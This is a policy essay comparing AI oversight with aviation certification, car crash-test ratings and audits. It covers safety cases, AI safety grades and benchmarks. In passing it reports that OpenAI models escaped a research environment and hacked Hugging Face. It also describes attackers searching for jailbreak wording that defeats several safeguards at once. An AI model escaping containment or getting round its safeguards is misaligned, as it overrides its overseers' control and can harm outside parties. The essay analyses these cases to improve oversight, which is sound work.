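*Certified Safe* uses the FAA as its model partly because of the agency's safety record. It counts two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count is out of date, because an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Flying remains very safe, but much of that safety depends on air traffic control and on what crews can see, and type certification has little effect on either.

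There are other reasons not to give certification all the credit. Airliners kept crashing fairly often for decades after 1927. Accident rates also differ widely between regions, even though airlines all over the world fly the same certified Boeing and Airbus models, so most of the difference must come from pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and local conditions.

Devanney goes further and doubts that FAA regulation has had much effect on safety. He cites 46,000 deaths in commercial crashes since 1960, without giving a source. Even if the number is right, judging the rules' effect would also require an estimate of how many people would have died without them. His better argument is that manufacturers have their own reason to be careful, because an unsafe aircraft can ruin them. He gives the example of de Havilland, the British maker of the Comet jet airliner.

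The Comet also shows what certification can miss. British authorities had certified it, but two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure, as repeated flights would, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Regulators later demanded much more evidence that an airframe could withstand repeated pressurization. Certification thus applied what the investigators had learned to every new design, including those of makers that might have preferred to ignore it. The credit is hard to divide, because certification gives investigators' advice more force, and much of the FAA's list comes from their work.

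Slow change in aircraft designs also helped. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing still makes versions of it, so a lesson from one accident can protect passengers for decades. Certification may partly explain the slow pace. Devanney suspects that the expense of certifying a new aircraft encouraged Boeing to adapt the old one for the 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes. Lessons about one frontier model's quirks may be out of date by the time investigators learn them, though lessons about security and safeguards should last longer.

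The market pressure that Devanney relies on is also weaker for AI, because many of the people a model could harm are not its developer's customers and can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor.

An AI regulator that copied only type certification could apply safety knowledge but not reliably acquire it. It would also need investigators with access to developers' records, and a system for staff to report near misses without fear of punishment for honest mistakes. Developers already learn from some of their own accidents. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models escaped a closed research environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then introduced closer monitoring and stricter isolation. After an aviation accident, the FAA can order every operator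 of the same equipment to make such changes.

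## Agreed test standards and quantified safety targets

Most of the requirements in an aircraft's certification basis come from settled standards. A settled standard has three parts: a stated requirement, an accepted way to show that a product meets it, and grounds to believe that a compliant product will be safe. The rule that limits catastrophic failures in airliners has all three, while a test with a pass mark has at most the first two.

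### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

The FAA requires that catastrophic failures of a large airliner be "extremely improbable". According to Dourado's *Personal aviation is about to get interesting*, the accepted meaning is one failure per billion flight hours. Regulators apply this figure to each type of catastrophic system failure, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, rather than to the aircraft as a whole.

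Regulators based the figure on accident records. At the time, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. For new designs, regulators therefore wanted such failures to cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave one in a billion flight hours for each. The 100 was a guess, but regulators can use later accident records to check whether the target was strict enough.

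No manufacturer could prove this by flight tests alone. For 95% confidence, the rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one aircraft, flying day and night, about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 would still need about 340 years.

Engineers avoid this by testing parts and calculating the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and can fly safely on either. The maker runs 100 pumps for 3,000 hours each, which takes about four months, and none fails. It can then be 95% confident that a pump fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. If the two pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

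1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

This is ten times better than the target. For a whole aircraft, engineers draw a fault tree, which starts with the catastrophe and works back through every combination of smaller failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities where several independent failures must occur together, and add them where any one would be enough.

The calculation is accurate only if the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in 100 comes from something that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fluid, the chance of losing both rises to 1 in 10 million, 100 times the target. Testing each pump separately would not reveal this shared cause. Engineers find such causes because they know how a pump works and what the two pumps share.

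### Software that has no failure rate

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't calculate a failure rate for it as they would for a pump. A program with a mistake in it fails whenever the same conditions arise, and a backup computer running the same program fails too. Manufacturers instead follow a standard for writing and checking the software, usually DO-178C, which the FAA (2024) accepts for aircraft systems.

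The amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure could do. Software is level A if its failure could be catastrophic, level C if its failure would reduce safety margins or add noticeably to the crew's work, and level E if its failure would have no effect on safety. At the stricter levels, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At level A, they must also show that their tests exercise every decision in the code, including each condition that can change the result.

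This gives less assurance than a measured failure rate. The main reason to trust the process is that airliners have used software developed this way for decades, and coding errors have rarely caused crashes. The process also checks the software only against its requirements. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software largely followed a dangerous specification.

Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, found that the FAA's software process depends on repeatable, deterministic results, complete traceability, and comprehensive tests of typical inputs, all of which they consider difficult to apply to AI. In a large neural network, an individual weight has no requirement of its own and no meaningful failure rate. Even the level A test of decisions becomes almost worthless, because a single input can run through practically all of the code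 that does the network's arithmetic while revealing very little about what the network has learned.

Redundancy is also harder to get. A second copy of a model fails on the same input as the first. A different model might not, but it probably learned from much the same text, so nobody can assume that the two fail independently. The same applies to the layers of safeguards around a frontier model. If a filter and the model's own refusals each miss one harmful request in 1,000, they both miss the same request one time in a million only if their failures are independent. An attacker who searches for wording that defeats both makes them fail together, like the contaminated fluid.

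### Neural networks in aircraft

Aircraft makers want to use neural networks for jobs such as recognising a runway in a camera image, so aviation regulators have had to face this problem too. Their progress is probably the most direct evidence of whether certification can work for such models.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, concedes that the industry has no method for assuring the safety of AI. Conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, whereas a neural network learns its task from data. The FAA decided to keep its existing safety rules and introduce AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses. It also wants separate methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The designer remains responsible for what either kind of system does.

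The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), similarly wants evidence that a system works within declared operating conditions. It suggests that regulators ask an applicant what the system should not be used for. Its first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover AI that assists people or works with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026 and the agency had not published its responses by September. A further proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

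US and European regulators also expect to rely on industry standards. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and don't change in service. The draft also stops at level C, so nobody could use it to approve a network whose failure might bring down the aircraft. A first ballot still drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but by late October EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December.

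A frontier model would fall outside this scope on almost every criterion. Developers train it partly by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. It has no single task, and the failures that matter most are catastrophic. It might qualify as unchanging in service if the developer froze the weights between releases.

Researchers have started on the harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safety argument for a hypothetical level A system. The FAA sponsored the study but has not adopted it as policy. After touchdown, a network would use images from cameras on the nose and wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and the direction it was pointing. The autopilot would then steer. The argument has to establish that the system's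 stated behaviour is what people need (intent), that the system behaves as stated (correctness), and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity).

Paul and colleagues found the approach promising but thought it needed more work. Innocuity would be especially hard to show for a frontier model, because nearly everything a general-purpose model can do is irrelevant to any one job, and some of it is dangerous. A runway network can do little besides find the centre line.

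It may still be possible to certify frontier models. The committee left out difficult techniques partly to finish a first issue, and a regulator might accept a much higher failure rate for a chatbot than for an airliner. But specialists in a heavily regulated industry have needed seven years to approach agreement on fixed networks that each do one task, and they have got this far by excluding most of what makes a frontier model useful.

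### The European code of practice

The European Union has probably gone furthest towards a written standard for frontier models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act until formal European standards exist. Signatories that develop the most capable models write a safety framework, assess risks such as help with biological weapons, and decide whether those risks are acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance and must justify them.

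Many of the code's requirements apply to the company more than to the model. Under Commitment 8, a developer must say who oversees risk, who is responsible for it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. It must also give those people enough money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* addressed how developers should interpret these requirements and what they should do first, and included a checklist for assigning the responsibilities.

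A developer could complete the checklist and still release a dangerous model. DO-178C also regulates a process, but it is backed by decades of flying experience, and the aircraft as a whole still has to meet a numerical safety target. The code doesn't have that kind of history yet, and it sets no numerical target. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the European and Californian rules, also draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. That standard doesn't specify how safe a model has to be either.

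Copying aviation's number would not help much, because somebody would first have to choose what to count. Flight hours are a natural unit for aircraft, since every passenger is exposed to the risk for the length of the flight. If a regulator allowed one catastrophe per billion requests, a model that answered a billion requests a day could cause one every day. A limit per year or per model would avoid this, but it would again require estimating how many attackers there are. Aviation regulators could also start from the accident rate of the aircraft already flying, whereas there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

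### Benchmarks that wear out

Public tests of AI models, usually called benchmarks, can be poor standards even though they produce a number that anyone can compare. In 2026 OpenAI audited two that developers commonly used to measure programming ability, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the automatic check rejected correct solutions in more than half of them.

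A model that remembers an answer looks more capable than it is, while a faulty check makes it look less capable. If a regulator used a test with these faults to set an upper limit on a dangerous skill, the faulty check would be more worrying, because it could let a dangerous model pass.

Aviation tests stay valid for longer than AI tests. Publishing the load a wing must bear makes the test fairer without making it easier. Publishing the questions in an AI test can ruin it, because models may memorise them. A regulator could keep the questions secret and replace them often, but developers would then know less about the standard they had to meet, and a pass in one year might not mean the same as a pass in the next.

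### Safety cases

Where no settled standard exists, the maker can write a safety case instead. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

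A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported by evidence. For Fable, Anthropic might claim that a public release gives hackers no more help than its older model, Opus 4.8, did. That would require at least four narrower claims: that the safeguards recognise nearly all hacking requests, that Opus 4.8 answers the blocked ones, that attackers can't easily get round this, and that nobody can steal the weights. Anthropic's tests bear directly on the first two. A critic who doubted the security of the data centres could challenge the fourth claim without disputing the test scores.

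Britain adopted this method for offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Platforms differ too much for one list of rules to cover every hazard, so since the 1990s each operator has had to identify the major dangers on its platform and argue that it has them under control. The safety regulator must accept the argument before the platform may operate.

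OpenAI endorsed safety cases in September 2026, for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Most proposals would intervene later, but OpenAI's models escaped in July, before their release, which is a good reason to intervene during training. The company's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

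The obvious objection to safety cases is that a maker can argue its way to any conclusion, since it picks the claims, gathers the evidence and usually wants to proceed. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed only a year or so earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case did not identify the danger that destroyed the aircraft and left many other hazards unresolved. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm this.

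Supporters can reply that the written argument at least allowed Haddon-Cave to identify what had gone wrong. A developer could also reduce the danger by stating beforehand what evidence would make it stop, and by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the argument. Such a team might have helped in OpenAI's own incident. A safety case for that training would presumably have relied on the claim that the models could not get out, and a hostile reviewer would have had good reason to test that claim.

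A reviewer can judge a safety case well only with some idea of what adequate evidence looks like. Offshore engineers know how gas explodes and how long a steel wall can withstand a fire, so they can tell a weak argument from a strong one even without a detailed rule. If an AI developer argues that a model is not hiding an ability, or that it will behave after release as it did in tests, a reviewer has much less established knowledge to check the argument against. A safety case removes the need for a complete list of requirements, but it still depends on much of the knowledge needed to write such a list.

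## Crash-test ratings and public safety grades for AI

Crash-test ratings rely on buyers and manufacturers to respond to them, whereas a safety case must persuade someone who can withhold approval. Several groups now publish similar ratings for AI companies and their models. These groups could start without a new law, but a regulator with the power to block AI models would need one.

### From a crash to a star rating

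Crash-test ratings assess safety beyond the legal minimum. American carmakers certify their own cars, though the government can test them afterwards and order a recall. In Europe, a public authority must approve each type of car before anyone may sell it. Euro NCAP gives zero stars to a car that meets the legal standards but lacks critical modern safety technology.

Raters put every car through the same crash so that they can compare the results. In one test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, a car travels at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that catches only the outer 25% of its front. This imitates the front corner of a car hitting a tree or another vehicle. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), engineers measure how far the crash pushed parts of the car into the cabin, read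 the instruments in a dummy the size of an average man, and judge how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. They then rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

Euro NCAP converts its measurements into points and the points into stars. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, describe the early scheme, in which a car could earn up to 16 points in a frontal crash and 18 in a side crash. Each band of eight points was worth another star, and 32 points or more earned a fifth. The scheme's designers had to choose these numbers, and Lie and Tingvall note that the weights did not reflect how much each aspect matters on the road.

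As cars improve, most of them come to score well, and the rating is then of little use to buyers. In 2019, 75% of the 55 cars Euro NCAP tested got five stars, according to a presentation by the organization. Euro NCAP therefore updates its criteria every three years, and a rating expires after six. Because the criteria change, an old car with five stars may be much less safe than a new one with four.

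### What the first results changed

Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, for seven popular small cars. At the time, British law required only one frontal crash test, at 30 mph. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* lists the scores out of four stars: the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three, four other cars got two, and the Rover 100 got one. In the Rover's crash, the dashboard and steering column moved back into the dummy.

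Manufacturers attacked the tests, saying that four stars were impossible and, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass. Five months later the Volvo S40 got four stars. This showed that the manufacturers were wrong about what was possible, which buyers could not have known without a public test. The result is not evidence that the ratings had already changed designs, because nobody can design a car in five months.

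The Rover 100 is the usual example of a rating's power. Evo, a motoring magazine, reports that the car's sales collapsed and that Rover withdrew it about six months after the results. But the car was an update of a 1980 design and might soon have been discontinued anyway, and the cars with two stars stayed on sale. The 2001 Renault Laguna, the first car with five stars, is better evidence that designs changed. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* credits the Laguna's score to better head protection in side impacts and better seatbelts, and says carmakers then began competing for five stars.

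### Whether better ratings mean fewer injuries

A high score is useful to buyers only if cars that do well in the laboratory also protect people on the road. This is hard to establish from accident records because police reports don't show how violent a crash was, so a safe car in a severe crash can look worse than a flimsy one in a mild crash.

Lie and Tingvall dealt with this by studying collisions between two cars, since both take part in the same crash. They used Swedish police reports from 1994 to early 2000. For each group of rated cars, they counted the crashes that severely or fatally injured both drivers (x₁), only the driver of the rated car (x₂), and only the driver of the other car (x₃). The relative risk is then

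R = (x₁ + x₂) / (x₁ + x₃)

For cars with three stars the counts were 68, 59 and 140, so R = 127/208, or 0.61. Their drivers suffered severe or fatal injuries 61% as often as the drivers they collided with. For cars with two stars, R was 0.92.

Part of this difference comes from weight, because a heavier car slows less abruptly when two cars collide. The three-star cars weighed 1,450 kg on average and the two-star cars 1,260 kg. After Lie and Tingvall adjusted for weight, the relative risk was 0.89 for two stars, 0.75 for three and 0.70 for four. They summarise this as cars with three or four stars being about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. The adjusted advantage over two-star cars alone is smaller, at 16% to 21%. They found no benefit for minor injuries, and the sample included only 20 deaths among drivers of rated cars.

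A much larger Swedish study reached a similar conclusion. In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, presented in 2019, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analysed 202,360 two-car crashes. Five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than two-star cars, and a 40% lower risk of death (plus or minus 16 percentage points).

In the United States, IIHS checked its test against frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. It divided driver deaths by the number of cars in such crashes and adjusted for the type and weight of the vehicle and for who was driving. Compared with drivers of cars rated poor, drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die, and drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11% less likely. The databases don't identify the kind of crash that the test imitates, so IIHS had to count all frontal crashes. It thinks, plausibly,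 that the benefit is much larger in the kind of crash the test imitates.

These studies don't prove that the ratings themselves made cars safer. Lie and Tingvall point out that a maker with high safety standards will generally do well in tests, and that a car designed entirely for the test might do badly on the road. Why a car is safer hardly matters to someone choosing one, as long as the better-rated cars are safer, but anyone who wants to improve another industry by publishing grades needs the grades to change what companies do.

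### Cars built for the test

IIHS introduced its small-overlap test in 2012 because nearly every car was doing well in an older test, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier, but people were still dying in crashes that involved less of the front. At first, only about 10% of cars earned a good rating in the new test, and 40% got a poor one. Thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

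The test used only the driver's side. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all with good ratings for driver protection. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for passenger protection. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

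Engineers who removed the bumper covers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue differed from one side to the other. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, so only a crash could show that they did much worse on the passenger's side. Their makers had probably used a stronger material, or one a few millimetres thicker, on one side.

Strengthening only the driver's side did protect drivers better, so it was not a trick like Volkswagen's emissions software. IIHS had encouraged makers to start with that side if doing so would help more cars sooner, since every car has a driver. Toyota said it had done this rather than wait to re-engineer both sides. However, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer who saw a "good" rating had no way to know that it did not cover passengers.

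Two of the SUVs also went through the older 40% test on the passenger's side and did well. IIHS was not surprised, because countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, and carmakers sell many models worldwide. Testers in those countries had unintentionally led carmakers to protect both sides in this type of crash.

IIHS considered choosing at random which side of the car to test, as it already did with roofs, according to the motoring journalist Mays. Instead it added a passenger-side test, which IIHS (2017) describes as virtually identical to the driver-side one. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that the midsize cars tested that year had no glaring structural weakness on the passenger side. By 2023 virtually every car did well on both tests. This is fairly encouraging for ratings, but the fix depended on the testers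 noticing the problem and looking for it themselves.

### Grades for AI companies

The best-known public grades for AI developers come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, whistleblowing and plans for controlling very advanced AI. They use published material and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the areas they know, and the institute averages them.

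Anthropic came first with C+, the highest grade any company has received so far. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got C, Meta D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, only Meta's grade had risen, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. Marks were lowest for plans to control future AI, where no company got more than D+. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

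The letter grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute lists it as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. A company with excellent safeguards could also do badly on some indicators, because they measure its opinions or its helpfulness to the institute. One records whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and another records whether it filled in the survey.

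eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* considers the index more useful for judging how a supplier is run than for ranking products. That seems a fair reading. A customer choosing between two models would learn little from a grade that includes each company's whistleblowing policy.

A narrower study from December 2025 graded only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All the graders worked for SaferAI, a non-profit. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The team published its reasons and the supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers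 can dispute any of them.

The results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately one that no AI company had met, so low scores partly reflect how young the industry is. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51%, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%.

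The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks use SaferAI's list of indicators and draw on its evidence, so agreement between the two on that subject is not really independent confirmation. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, because Meta made more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". But indices that look at more than the framework put Google DeepMind well ahead.

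### Grades for AI models

AILuminate is closer to a crash test, because its makers run the models. MLCommons, a non-profit that also measures the speed of AI hardware, released it in December 2024. MLCommons president Peter Mattson introduced it with a comparison to cars, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration between universities and industry that included employees of Google and Meta, whose models the benchmark grades.

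The test sends a model thousands of prompts in 12 categories, from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation and unqualified financial advice. A group of other AI models trained for the purpose classifies each answer as following or breaking the rules, and people check a small share of the results. MLCommons has written 24,000 prompts for each language and keeps half of them secret for the official test. The secrecy is a reasonable defence against developers who train their models on the questions, a little like choosing at random which side of a car to test.

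MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* has five grades, from Poor to Excellent, and bases most of them on how a model compares with a reference made from the two best-performing small models that anyone can download. A model is graded Good if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many bad answers as the reference. For example, if the reference gave bad answers to a hypothetical 1% of 12,000 prompts, a model with 60 to 180 bad answers would be graded Good. Only Excellent has a fixed limit, which is fewer than one bad answer in 1,000, or fewer than 12 in 12,000.

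None of the 15 systems in the first published results achieved it. Four were Very Good, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and eight were Good, including GPT-4o. Mistral Large rose from Fair to Good when a filter checked its answers, so here too the grade applies to the whole product, not just the model. All 15 systems date from 2024, and developers have since replaced most of them.

The table compares the three sets of grades for six companies. The grades date from different times and measure different things, so averaging them makes no sense.

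| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | MLCommons, for a model from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | Very Good (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | Good (GPT-4o) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | Good (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | Good (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| xAI | F | 16% | No grade in these results |
| Mistral | F | No framework to grade | Fair (Mistral Large) |

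MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate uses artificial prompts and stops after a single answer, so it can't detect a model that gives unsafe answers only after an hour of persuasion. It also acknowledges that the automated judges make mistakes. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined AILuminate and 25 other AI tests for ways they could mislead someone making a real decision, and found at least one significant risk in each. They credited AILuminate for limiting when developers can run the official test and for keeping its judging system private. However, several of them had also worked on AILuminate, and their scores are expert estimates.

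A more serious weakness is that tests with ordinary prompts reveal little about how a model handles a determined attacker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned ratings of Good or Very Good under normal use, but every model tested became less safe when given jailbreak prompts. The SUVs that protected only the driver had a similar gap, but attackers, unlike crashes, look for the weaker side.

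MLCommons has a separate, harder jailbreak test, which is still a draft. It currently concentrates on models that anyone can download, and the report doesn't name them. Leaving models unnamed is normal for a test in development, but it means the test puts no public pressure on any particular company. Euro NCAP, by contrast, named the Rover 100 in its first batch of crash tests.

Buyers may also confuse grades that have similar names but measure different things. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), which is still preliminary, grades models on criteria including human rights, support for democracy and historical accuracy. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A, while the Future of Life Institute gave the model's developer, Anthropic, a C+. Both grades could be right, but a hospital couldn't use either to determine whether the model is safe for its patients.

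### Grades without injury data

Nobody has yet checked AI grades against real-world harm, as Lie and Tingvall did for crash-test stars. Such a study would need a record of who was harmed, which model was involved and how many people had used it. Police record the make of a crashed car, but the victim of an online fraud usually can't tell whether a model wrote the message, or which one.

The Future of Life Institute does consider real harm. Its reviewers marked companies down for lawsuits over suicides, and xAI for reports that its model Grok had produced sexual images of children. These cases are relevant evidence, but they don't show how often a model causes harm relative to how much it is used. A company with ten times as many users will probably face more lawsuits even if its model is somewhat safer. Lie and Tingvall could compare each car with the other car in the same crash, but most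 harm from AI involves no second system that could serve as a comparison.

Time is another difficulty. The first Swedish study needed six years of crashes, by which time a frontier model is long out of use.

Euro NCAP also began publishing its ratings in 1997 without a study comparing its stars with accidents, and that evidence came later. This is a fair defence of AI grades. But research had already linked forces on the head and chest to injuries, so Euro NCAP had reason to treat a dummy's readings as signs of danger. The corresponding link for AI is whether a dangerous answer helps someone do harm. Hong and colleagues tried to measure this in their laboratory trial, without a clear result. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship models it graded.

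The most practical place to start would be harms that are common enough to count. For example, researchers could compare how often models with different grades give dangerous medical advice in real conversations. That would not validate a grade for weapons risk, but it would show whether the test's prompts resemble what people ask.

### Grades for what companies write

IIHS crashes the cars it rates, while Stelling and colleagues rate AI companies on what they have promised. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies publish, though it also uses benchmark scores and news reports. Neither can check most of the companies' claims. Under a similar system for cars, the RAV4 might have scored well if Toyota had thoroughly described how it protects passengers.

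Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they record whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. A company could score well for setting danger thresholds that are far too high, or for making commitments it later breaks. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the document in which developers normally report them. A careful company that puts little in writing, on the other hand, will get a low score.

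Writing for a grader is also much cheaper than building for a crash test. The carmakers who strengthened only one side of their cars still had to add metal, and drivers benefited. A company can improve its framework's grade by replacing "we may" with "we will". Under California law, though, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. The fine makes commitments more meaningful, but it also rewards vagueness, because a vague promise is harder to break. Grades therefore encourage firm wording while fines discourage it, and company lawyers will probably care more about the fines.

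Grading documents is still useful because a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no outcome to measure, and a company's plans may be the best evidence available. Public grading also makes it harder for companies to weaken a promise quietly, as the criticism of the four companies' pause commitments shows. But graders should label each grade with what it covers, since "34% for written commitments" would mislead fewer people than "34% for safety".

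### Buyers and victims

Most people who pay for a car with a five-star crash-test rating want to protect themselves and their families. The rating works because the person who reads it and buys the car often rides in it too, or is close to someone who does.

Some AI harms fit this pattern. A user who asks about a medicine or confides a suicidal thought is at risk from the answer, and could sensibly choose a model with a better grade. But a bank that buys a model for its staff has little direct interest in whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. It may even prefer weaker safeguards if stronger ones often refuse harmless requests. An attacker could also use the grades to find the model most likely to help. Car raters have not had this problem, because people don't choose a car for its poor safety rating.

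Euro NCAP also scores how well cars protect pedestrians, who don't choose the car that hits them. In 1997, no car in the first batch got more than two stars for this. Cars have improved since then, and the scores correspond to real injuries. *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, by Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues, compared cars with one and two pedestrian stars in Swedish crashes where the speed limit was 50 km/h or less. Pedestrians hit by two-star cars had a 17% lower average risk of any lasting impairment and a 38% lower risk of a more serious one (10% or more on a medical scale). In 2020, according to Auto Express, Euro NCAP also began to test how much danger a heavy car poses to people in smaller ones.

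This shows that a rating can protect people who didn't buy the product, but that depends on how the rating is calculated. Until 2025, a car's weakest area limited its overall star rating, so a maker that wanted to advertise five stars had to protect pedestrians even if its customers didn't think about them. Strandroth and colleagues attribute the more pedestrian-friendly car fronts to both regulation and consumer tests.

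An AI grade could copy this rule. A model that gave good medical advice and kept secrets well would still get a low overall grade if it readily helped with weapons. The Future of Life Institute instead averages its six areas, so a good mark in one can offset a bad mark in another. Even the stricter rule would influence companies only if buyers cared enough about the overall grade to give up a cheaper or more obliging model. There is little sign of that yet, as no company has earned an overall B in the index's four editions.

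Investors and businesses may also use safety grades. Stelling and colleagues expect investors to use their scores to judge a developer's exposure to risk, and expect firms that build products on a model to check what liability they might inherit. They also cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. A large employer can ask its suppliers questions that a private user can't, and may drop a supplier whose answers are poor.

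Insurers look like the most promising of these readers because they already have a financial reason to want cars that injure fewer strangers. If a driver is liable for injuring a pedestrian, the insurer pays. Insurers would have the same reason to study AI grades if courts regularly held developers, or the firms that deploy their models, liable for misuse. But an insurer can only pay for losses it can afford, and the worst harms people fear from frontier models would far exceed the limits of any policy.

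## Financial statement audits and audits of AI developers

Most of the evidence about an AI developer's safety is private, and the people who hold it want to look good, so investors have difficulty relying on the developer's own account. Shareholders have long had the same problem with company accounts. Several proposals would have independent auditors examine the developer's evidence, as they already do in finance.

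### How an auditor reaches an opinion

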